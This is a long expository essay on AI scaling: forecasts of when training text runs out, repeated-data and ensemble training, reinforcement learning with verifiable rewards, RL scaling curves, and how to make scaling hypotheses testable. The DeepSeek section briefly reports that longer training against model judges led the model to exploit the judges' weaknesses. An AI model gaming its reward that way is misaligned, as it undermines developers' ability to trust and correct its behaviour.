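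## Changes to training for scarce data and multi-step reasoning

More efficient attention and mixtures of experts let developers do more with the same compute, but they don't make up for a shortage of training text or train a model to work through problems that take many steps. Developers have dealt with these two limits mainly by changing how they train models, and both changes have given them new ways to use compute.

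### When public text runs out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known forecast of when developers will have used all public text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they revised in 2024. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they reached a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but developers can train on that portion several times. After both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens.

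The largest training sets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The median forecast is therefore 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. A model trained on 400 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would have 20 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 20 trillion × 400 trillion, or about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is about 2,400 times the estimated compute of GPT-4. If developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, they will reach the limit about a year earlier.

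MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens, about a fourteenth of the estimated stock, but most of the largest AI companies don't publish such figures. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found their latest large pretraining runs disappointing, and several prominent researchers blamed a lack of good data. Leading models were then using about 15 trillion tokens. If the researchers were right, good text had become scarce long before text in general. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists mathematics, medicine, high-quality code and languages other than English as areas where the shortage is already acute.

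The obvious ways to get more training data don't help for long. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social media might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate privacy. All the images and video on the web are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens. Even if they were as useful as text, they would last less than two years at the current rate of growth.

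### Getting more out of the same text

A developer can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what this costs. They found that U tokens of text, repeated R times after the first pass, are worth about as much as

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

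fresh tokens, where R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. The table shows what the formula gives for each token of original text.

| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training a model on the same text four times is nearly as good as training it once on four times as much text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that read 178 billion tokens once. Adding computer code to the training data also roughly doubled the effective amount of text, even when the researchers tested the model only on ordinary language.

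The formula underestimates the loss after many passes over the same data. In some of the runs, the loss began to rise partway through training, which the formula doesn't account for. This is overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens and first tried the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Beyond a certain point, more repetition or a larger model made the results worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained with its best number of passes over the text.

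The first remedy was stronger weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step, so a parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it away from zero. This makes the model less likely to memorize individual passages. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

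The second remedy was to train an ensemble, which is a group of models trained on the same text from different random starting points, and average their predictions. Ensembles may help because a single model tends to rely on one useful pattern when the text contains several, and each model in an ensemble may find a different one. When the total number of parameters was large enough, an ensemble did better than a single model of the same total size. For example, two models with 300 million parameters each did better than one with 600 million.

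The researchers extended their curves to infinitely large models and ensembles to estimate the lowest loss each method could reach with 200 million tokens. They then estimated how much more text the usual approach would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Lowest loss | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating text and enlarging the model | 3.75 | None |
| With stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
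| With ensembles as well | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The models that the researchers trained came fairly close to the savings estimated for an infinite ensemble, which no one can train. The best single model reduced the text needed by a factor of 2.09, and an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reduced it by a factor of 3.75. If each of the five is trained on the text 16 times, as the researchers' rule for ensembles suggests, the ensemble needs about 11,000 times as much compute as one small model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. These methods therefore let a developer use less text, but only with a very large increase in compute.

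This is a clear example of the kind of bottleneck the weak hypothesis describes. With the usual settings, more scale made the model worse, not just too expensive, and two techniques much older than the Transformer solved the problem. A supporter of the strong hypothesis could reply that changing the weight decay is only tuning. The researchers' curves also suggest that the saving stays the same with more text, but they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated stock of public text is 250,000 times as large.

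Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data, but part of it comes from better settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, while the run on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings.

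An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model. To avoid this, the researchers had an ensemble of eight small models write new text, mixed it with the original text, and trained one small model on the mixture. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even a single model could improve a fresh copy of itself in this way, which is surprising because its only source of information was the original 200 million tokens. One theory is that the copy combines what its teacher learned with what it would have learned from its own random starting point, like a small ensemble.

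Models can produce huge amounts of synthetic text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models that train repeatedly on the output of other models can lose the variety of human writing, although adding human text reduces this problem. The evidence on how much synthetic text helps is mixed. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output and discard mistakes.

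### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes direct use of such checks, because a program decides which of the model's attempts earn a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which includes a problem about the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. With a = 3, the task is to find the sum of all real solutions of

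√(3 − √(3 + x)) = x

Squaring both sides twice gives x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0, which has four solutions: 1, −2, about 2.30 and about −1.30. Adding them up without checking them gives 0, which is wrong. Squaring can introduce false solutions, and only x = 1 satisfies the original equation, so the right answer is 1.

Training on this problem has three steps:

- The model writes 16 attempts. Because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the attempts differ.
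- A program compares the final answer of each attempt with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody grades the reasoning.
- The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek's algorithm measures how much better or worse an attempt is by

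A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where r_i is the reward of attempt i. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to this number, but limits how far the probabilities can move in one step. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

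Suppose that six of the attempts check their solutions by substituting them into the original equation, including three of the four right attempts and three of the twelve wrong ones. The numbers add up to 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5, for attempts with a check and about −3.5 for those without. The model becomes more likely to check its solutions without being told to, and this habit then helps with other problems.

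Checking takes extra tokens, so if longer attempts are right more often, training makes the model's answers longer. This increases test-time compute, the compute used while a model works on an answer. People could always ask a model to write more, but the extra tokens helped little until the model learned to use them to check its work and try other approaches.

### What DeepSeek achieved

DeepSeek first used this method to train R1-Zero, starting from a base model that had seen no worked examples of reasoning after pretraining. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts, accuracy reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's.

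R1-Zero's answers grew steadily during training, to many thousands of tokens. At one point the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often, usually before going back over an earlier step. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 training steps, and both answer length and accuracy jumped.

Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for staying in one language, and further training on writing and other general tasks. The language reward slightly reduced accuracy. For general tasks, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek used other models as judges. It did this only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training led the model to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

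*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. With this change in training method, DeepSeek greatly improved the base model's performance in contest mathematics without changing its architecture or training it on more text.

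### Ceilings and efficiency

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where

- R is the share of attempts that are right on problems held back from training, and R₀ is its value at the start;
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning;
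- A is the ceiling, which performance approaches as C grows;
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain;
- B determines how steeply performance rises.

Their best recipe had a B of about 2, which means a model makes half of its possible gain by C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid, and 99% by ten times. Beyond that, more reinforcement learning adds almost nothing unless the developer raises the ceiling. The fitted curves predicted longer runs well. One fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the results up to 100,000.

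The researchers then changed one part of the training method at a time. Some changes raised the highest performance the model could reach, while others mainly reduced the compute needed to reach it.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, but slower progress at first |
| More problems in each training step | Higher ceiling, but slower progress at first |
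| A different formula for turning rewards into updates | Higher ceiling |
| 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Writing new attempts without waiting for each training step to finish | Less compute |
| Different ways of averaging over attempts | Mostly less compute |

The precision of the last layer matters because developers use one program to generate attempts and another to train on them. The two programs round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates.

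The division between ceiling and efficiency is less sharp than it appears in the table. When the researchers combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Even the last layer's precision made little difference to their smaller model, though it still helped the larger one. A change that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may therefore do little for a good one.

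These results support both sides. Each recipe had a performance ceiling that more reinforcement learning could not raise, so further progress required a change of method, as the weak hypothesis predicts. But using a larger model also raised the ceiling substantially. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token outperformed a dense 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

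The study also partly answers Patel's objection to Amodei that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. It appeared four months before their interview, though it covers two fairly small models and mostly mathematics. Amodei's claim that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute could describe the middle of the same S-shaped curve, where it is nearly straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to two training runs and found that they matched the data almost equally well. When they continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming began to level off. Predictions for programming and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics.

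### What more reinforcement learning costs

Toby Ord objects that pretraining needs exponentially more compute for steady gains, and he thinks reinforcement learning is much worse. He compared the two halves of OpenAI's chart for o1, where a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second rise is about half as steep, so getting from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar rate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000 times.

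One reason is that the model receives little information. In pretraining, it gets the right answer for every token, whereas in RLVR it may get a single reward of 1 or 0 for an attempt many thousands of tokens long. Ord estimates that RLVR provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still inexpensive at first because developers started with so little. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more cheap jump before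 further progress from reinforcement learning became unaffordable.

Ord also argues that most of the gain in early reasoning models came from longer answers. In one example, reinforcement learning moderately improved accuracy at a fixed answer length, but it also let the model benefit from answers about 30 times as long, which improved accuracy much more. A company pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

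Ord's figures are rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, so he had to infer them, and because the slopes come from one kind of mathematics contest. He also assumes that the method stays about as efficient as it was, but Khatri and colleagues found many ways to improve it, each of which lets a developer get better results with the same compute. His argument is therefore stronger against scaling up a fixed method, as the strong hypothesis proposes, than against reinforcement learning in general.

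Ord's exchange rates also give a rough idea of how much RLVR initially helped. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is about as large as the gain from a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. Ord cites estimates that 1,000 times as much test-time compute helps about as much as 100 times the training compute. At that rate, R1-Zero's improvement was equivalent to using about 22 times as much pretraining compute. To match it through pretraining, a developer who scaled up model size and text equally would have needed nearly five times as much text and, at the usual growth in compute, a little over two more years. The estimate may be far off because it mixes results from very different tasks, including a board game. But it suggests that scale alone might eventually have produced the same scores, and that companies had a strong reason to use RLVR rather than wait.

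### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

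The models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The researchers read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems to see whether they had just guessed. For 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

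Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, using a different approach for each. Training rewards the first approach, and afterwards the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second never. Its average score on one attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but the expected share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

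Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what it can learn. In their tests, distillation from a stronger model added new ways of reasoning. However, the RLVR-trained models they tested had received little reinforcement learning by the standards of large companies, and the researchers suggest that more might change the result. ProRL, a 2025 study that trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours, reported solutions that the base model had not found.

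More recent evidence shows both effects. Cheng and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the base model with one attempt but worse with 1,024. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised Qwen3's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

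They also compared the strategies that Qwen3 used on 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a much faster method.

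That doesn't prove that training created the strategy, because a base model that uses a strategy 3% of the time has a 61% chance of not showing it in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that making rare strategies more common can by itself increase the number of problems solved, even with 1,024 attempts. But the set of strategies in their model is fixed from the start, so the proof can't show that real training never adds one.

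The dispute may matter less for people using a model than for the future of scaling. For users, a base model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can identify that answer, and even then each answer takes 256 times the compute. For scaling, if RLVR only draws out abilities gained in pretraining, then pretraining remains the main source of new abilities, and the benefits of RLVR will run out unless developers also build better base models. If RLVR can add abilities, developers could keep improving models with much less new text.

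### Better models with less training compute

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came out about six months later and was more capable. GPT-4.5 was a very large model of the older kind, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied much more on reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and this change of method improved the model more than a larger training run had improved GPT-4.5.

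Epoch AI's figures for the whole field are consistent with this. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one index, and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The dates are close enough to suggest a connection, but they don't match exactly, and developers were also improving their data during those years.

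On the strong reading, developers found a new kind of compute to scale up. They had used little compute for reinforcement learning before o1, then used more than ten times as much for o3, and performance rose with it. Reinforcement learning itself is decades old, and the Transformer stayed the same. On this view, "scale" should now include the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating answers, and counting only pretraining would miss most of the growth.

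On the weak reading, the change of method came first. Before RLVR, spending ten times as much compute on a model's reasoning would have had little effect, because the model hadn't been trained to use it. GPT-4.5, made mostly by scaling up the older method, was an improvement, but a smaller, differently trained model soon overtook it. The weak reading explains this order of events better than the strong one. But once the new method existed, most of the later improvement may have come from scaling it up, so the strong reading is also needed to explain the speed of progress since.

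Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 show the best score still rising by about 14 points a year. Progress should have slowed over that year if Ord was right that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly exhausted in October 2025. Companies may have found more efficient methods or paid the higher cost, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which.

### Rapid progress on ARC-AGI

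Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure whether a system can solve problems it could not have memorized. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few grids of colored squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best score rose from 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in July 2026.

If training compute grew fourfold a year, it increased only about fivefold in those 14 months. Earlier results give no reason to expect such an effect from five times as much pretraining, so most of the improvement probably came from reinforcement learning, longer answers and other changes of method. The puzzles suit RLVR because a program can check a grid as easily as a number, and developers can generate any number of similar puzzles. The rise may therefore partly reflect practice with this kind of puzzle. Skills learned in this way don't always carry over to other tasks.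 When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, is harder to practice for. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored about 0.5% at first, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has standard software for connecting every model to the games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this software in September, and 99.9% on the same day with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input during a long game.

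A better way of handling the record of earlier moves produced the 37-point difference, without more scale or any change to the model's architecture or training. At least part of what looked like an inability to learn unfamiliar rules was therefore a problem of memory. This is evidence against the view that such games need a fundamentally new idea. Like giving a model a calculator, the change fits the spirit of the weak hypothesis but not the textbook's definition. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, and doesn't claim that either score makes Astra an AGI.

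## What counts as incremental, and what would refute the thesis

Better handling of a game's earlier moves is clearly an incremental change, but the Transformer is harder to classify. Hassabis counts it as a breakthrough, while the textbook chapter *Scaling* lists it with better optimizers and learning-rate schedules as an improvement that makes better use of existing compute. The weak hypothesis and the breakthrough view disagree mainly about whether incremental changes are enough, so no result can settle the dispute if people can classify changes however they like.

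### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest way to judge whether a change is incremental is by how much of the existing training pipeline it leaves in place. Beren Millidge's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists five components that must all work before scaling succeeds: the training objective, the data, the architecture, the optimizer with its settings, and the infrastructure for large training runs. Counting how many of these a change replaces gives only a rough measure, because replacing the whole network counts as replacing one component.

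A change's effect on the scaling curve is closer to what the strong and weak hypotheses disagree about. A change that only shifts the curve has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, so a developer could in principle have achieved the same improvement by buying more compute. No fixed multiple of compute can match a change that raises the exponent or the ceiling.

This difference is hard to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a higher exponent for the Transformer than for the LSTM in its experiments. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time, and judged the effect negligible. But a formula with gradually changing exponents could miss a single jump when one architecture replaces another.

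Ceilings are no easier to use as a criterion. Cheng and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the plateau typically appears only with far more compute than most researchers have. The criterion can also classify a minor change as a breakthrough. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, more precise rounding in a model's last layer raised the ceiling.

A third option is to ask whether researchers found the change through routine search or through a new concept. In a routine search, they try variants of known methods and keep the best. Khatri and colleagues built their recipe this way, from published methods. The distinction matters for forecasting because a company can pay for more searching but can't plan when a new concept will arrive. However, the distinction can be hard to draw, because almost every idea builds on earlier ones. Researchers were adding attention to recurrent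 networks years before the Transformer, which kept the attention and removed the recurrence. Removing it could count as the last step of a search or as a new concept.

Defining a breakthrough by the size of its gain requires choosing a threshold, which makes the test less objective than it looks. According to Amodei, leading companies occasionally find tenfold gains, so a tenfold threshold would make breakthroughs fairly ordinary. The gain can also depend on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so it would count as incremental in a small experiment and as a breakthrough in a large training run.

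Some changes may have no meaningful compute-equivalent gain. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes paradigm shifts as attempts to do something different rather than do the same thing more efficiently. He also includes RLVR among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency.

### Where the verdicts conflict

The table applies the four criteria to three past changes and two possible future ones. In it, a change counts as incremental if it replaces at most one of Millidge's five components or if its gain is below 10.

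| Change | Pipeline | Scaling curve | Origin | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Incremental: new architecture, same objective | Disputed: higher exponent in experiments, little change in historical fits | Disputed: attention was older, removing recurrence was new | Breakthrough: about 77× at 2017 compute |
| Mixture of experts | Incremental: changes part of the architecture | Disputed: constant or growing gain | Incremental: the idea dates from 1991 | Incremental at 2–3×, borderline at the higher estimates of 7–20× |
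| RLVR | Disputed: replaces nothing, but adds an objective and new data | Disputed: the base model may set the ceiling | Incremental: an old method applied to language models | Borderline: about 10× |
| LeCun's architecture | Breakthrough: new objective, architecture and main source of data | Unknown | Leans towards breakthrough: a new design with some old parts | Unknown |
| A fix for continual learning | Depends on the fix | Possibly no effect | Unknown until someone finds it | Possibly none on standard tests |

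The figure for RLVR is an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites. They compared reasoning models with conventional ones and found a gain equivalent to using 10 times the pretraining compute, though the reasoning models used much more compute per answer.

Whether the Transformer counts as incremental depends on whether we use the first or the last criterion, and the choice also affects how we classify people. Hassabis expects AGI to need one or two more advances of the Transformer's size. He could be a supporter of the weak hypothesis if we go by the pipeline, but if we go by the size of the gain, the advances he expects are breakthroughs.

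LeCun's architecture is the clearest case of a breakthrough by the criteria anyone can apply today, although *Scaling* lists it as possible support for the weak hypothesis.

Continual learning matters most for the future, and two of the criteria could fail completely when applied to it. Developers measure pretraining loss before a model's release, so a method that helps only after release might not change the scaling curve. Standard tests start afresh with each question, so they might not show a gain either. By both measures, the method would look incremental even if it were the only thing current systems lacked.

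The pipeline criterion is the most useful of the four for predictions. Anyone can apply it to a description of a system without knowing how well the system works, whereas measuring the curve or the size of the gain requires large training runs. But it favors the weak hypothesis, because under it a future architecture would count as incremental even if it differed from the Transformer as much as the Transformer did from the LSTM. Supporters of the breakthrough view might reasonably refuse to bet on those terms.

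### Labels chosen after the fact

If nobody defines "incremental" in advance, a supporter of the weak hypothesis can explain any outcome. Because RLVR worked, the supporter can call it a targeted change. Continual learning remains unsolved, which the supporter can describe as a bottleneck that developers have not fixed yet. If the solution is a very different kind of network, the supporter can still call it incremental because it will have something in common with older ones.

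The philosopher Karl Popper objected to theories of this kind. According to Deborah Mayo's book chapter *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019), he distinguished science from pseudoscience by whether a theory could be tested and refuted. One of his targets was Alfred Adler's psychology. Adler could use feelings of inferiority to explain both why one man pushes a child into the water and why another gives his life to save the child. Since the theory fitted either act, neither was evidence for it.

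Defenders of the strong hypothesis can likewise avoid refutation by widening the meaning of "scale". Millidge observes that since GPT-3 the industry has applied the word in turn to parameters, compute, the quantity and quality of data, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. He thinks clear scaling laws exist only for the loss of models trained on different amounts of the same kind of text, and that people use those laws to lend credibility to much broader claims. Amodei's list of ingredients allows similar widening because it includes any objective that can keep scaling.

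An essay on a personal website, *The scaling hypothesis: evidence for and against*, proposes that capability scales with "effectively-used compute, not raw compute". This could make the hypothesis true by definition, because whenever a new method improves a model without more compute, a supporter can say that the model now uses its compute more effectively. To avoid this, a supporter would have to define scale in FLOP and say which methods count as existing ones.

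Supporters of the breakthrough view can wait until somebody builds AGI and then call the last important change a breakthrough. The rules of one market on the prediction site Manifold come close to building this in. Traders bet on whether the Transformer was the last technology that AGI needed, and the outcome will depend partly on what leading researchers say after AGI arrives.

Even with a fixed definition of "incremental", some tests would be inconclusive. An article in Scientific American argues that strict falsification cannot work even in principle, because an experimental result is not a simple fact taken directly from nature. In machine learning, for example, Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale a Transformer trained with the simple optimizer SGD on batches larger than 128. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for this purpose, but a 2025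 study by Teodora Srećković and colleagues found only a small difference once the settings were right. A training run may therefore fail because of its settings rather than its method.

### Which claims about scaling can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the power-law claim about error testable, because it would be false if error stopped falling as compute grew. They add that the claim is uninteresting by itself, because people care about error only as a sign of ability.

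An idea they call the compression hypothesis links the two. Like Branwen, many researchers infer that a model that predicts new text well has compressed what it read into something like a simulation of whatever produced the text. Kenneth Li and colleagues found some evidence for this in a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board, which influenced its moves.

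They object to the claim about emerging abilities because it defines an emergent ability as one that appears both suddenly and unpredictably. A supporter therefore can't say which ability will appear or at what scale, so no missing ability counts against the claim. Cognitive scientists also speak of emergence, but they start from abilities that people are known to have and try to explain how simpler processes produce them, so their theories can fail.

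Measurement is another problem. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists think the tests measure something general. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that language models' scores on IQ tests don't show this pattern, so a high score may not mean what it would for a person. They recommend registering predictions before an experiment and using several scoring rules, including ones that give partial credit.

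The contrast they draw is too sharp on both sides. The power-law claim is easy to refute only if its exact form is fixed. The Chinchilla law already flattens as loss approaches its floor, and *Scaling* describes "broken" scaling laws, which join several power laws with different slopes. A supporter who can add enough breaks could fit a plateau too.

Supporters of scaling also don't have to make unpredictability part of their claim. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that the hypothesis was difficult to prove in advance, but he still expected models to solve many benchmarks like WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. This forecast specifies both a kind of test and a scale, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend.

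Their criticism still applies to the three positions on AGI because of the logical form of each. The strong hypothesis is that some amount of scale will be enough, so a failure at one scale doesn't refute it, because a larger scale might still work. The breakthrough view is easier to refute, since a single AGI built without a fundamentally new idea would disprove it.

The weak scaling hypothesis claims that scale cannot affordably remove a certain bottleneck, and that some incremental change will. A single scaled-up model could refute the first claim, but no number of failed attempts can refute the second, because the next one might succeed. To make the second claim testable, a supporter has to name the bottleneck, the permitted changes and a deadline.

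### Tests stated in advance

Some forecasts already have deadlines, but they concern whether the Transformer will remain the leading architecture. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that follows the bet, gave this a 64% chance. In October 2025, 19 forecasters on a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), put the chance at 98%.

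Part of the difference may come from what people count as a Transformer. Another Manifold market requires attention to do most of the mixing between tokens. It accepts linear attention but excludes recurrent networks, although linear attention is a kind of recurrent network. Kimi K3, which uses linear attention in most of its layers, might or might not count as a Transformer under these rules.

We will also learn little about AGI from the wager. If the Transformer still leads in 2027, either the strong or the weak hypothesis could be right. The breakthrough view could be right too, since the breakthrough might come later. If another architecture leads, people will disagree about whether the change was incremental.

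A better test would use a bottleneck that supporters of the breakthrough view have named, such as learning on the job. Suppose researchers give new employees and an AI system the same job for six months. The system may keep notes, but nobody may write special software for the job. The employees and the system each get a learning score, which is the share of the tasks they failed in the first week that they can do at the end. The gap is the employees' score minus the system's. The table uses this gap and counts how many components of the leading language models of October 2026 have been replaced.

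| Position | What would count against it | Measure | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hypothesis | A hundredfold increase in training compute, with methods unchanged, closes less than a tenth of the gap | Learning score | October 2026 to early 2030 |
| Weak hypothesis: small changes are enough | No system with at most one component replaced has closed even half of the gap | Learning score | October 2026 to October 2031 |
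| Weak hypothesis: scale is the main driver | The compute of the largest training runs less than doubles, but progress continues at its recent rate | A rise of at least 28 points in Epoch AI's index of test scores | October 2026 to October 2028 |
| Breakthrough view | A system with at most one component replaced closes the whole gap and matches people on most other cognitive tasks | Learning score, and a set of tests chosen in advance | October 2026 to October 2031 |

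Training compute here includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years and four months. If each hundredfold increase closed a tenth of the original gap, closing all of it would take 10²⁰ times the compute, which nobody could pay for. Five years would allow about a thousandfold increase and give researchers plenty of time to try small changes. If more than half of the gap closed in that time, but not all of it, the result would not settle whether the weak hypothesis or the breakthrough view is correct.

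Supporters can argue about these thresholds now, before they know which side the results will favor. They would also have to agree on how much modification counts as replacing a component. Otherwise a series of small changes could replace the whole pipeline without any single change counting as a breakthrough.

The strong hypothesis would be the hardest to test, because no company has a commercial reason to use a hundred times as much compute on old methods. Researchers could run a smaller version of the test by training small, medium and large models with one recipe and comparing their learning scores. If the scores hardly rose with size, the result would seriously weaken the strong hypothesis well before 2030. Its supporters could still hope for a jump at a larger scale, but they would have to say at what scale they expected it.
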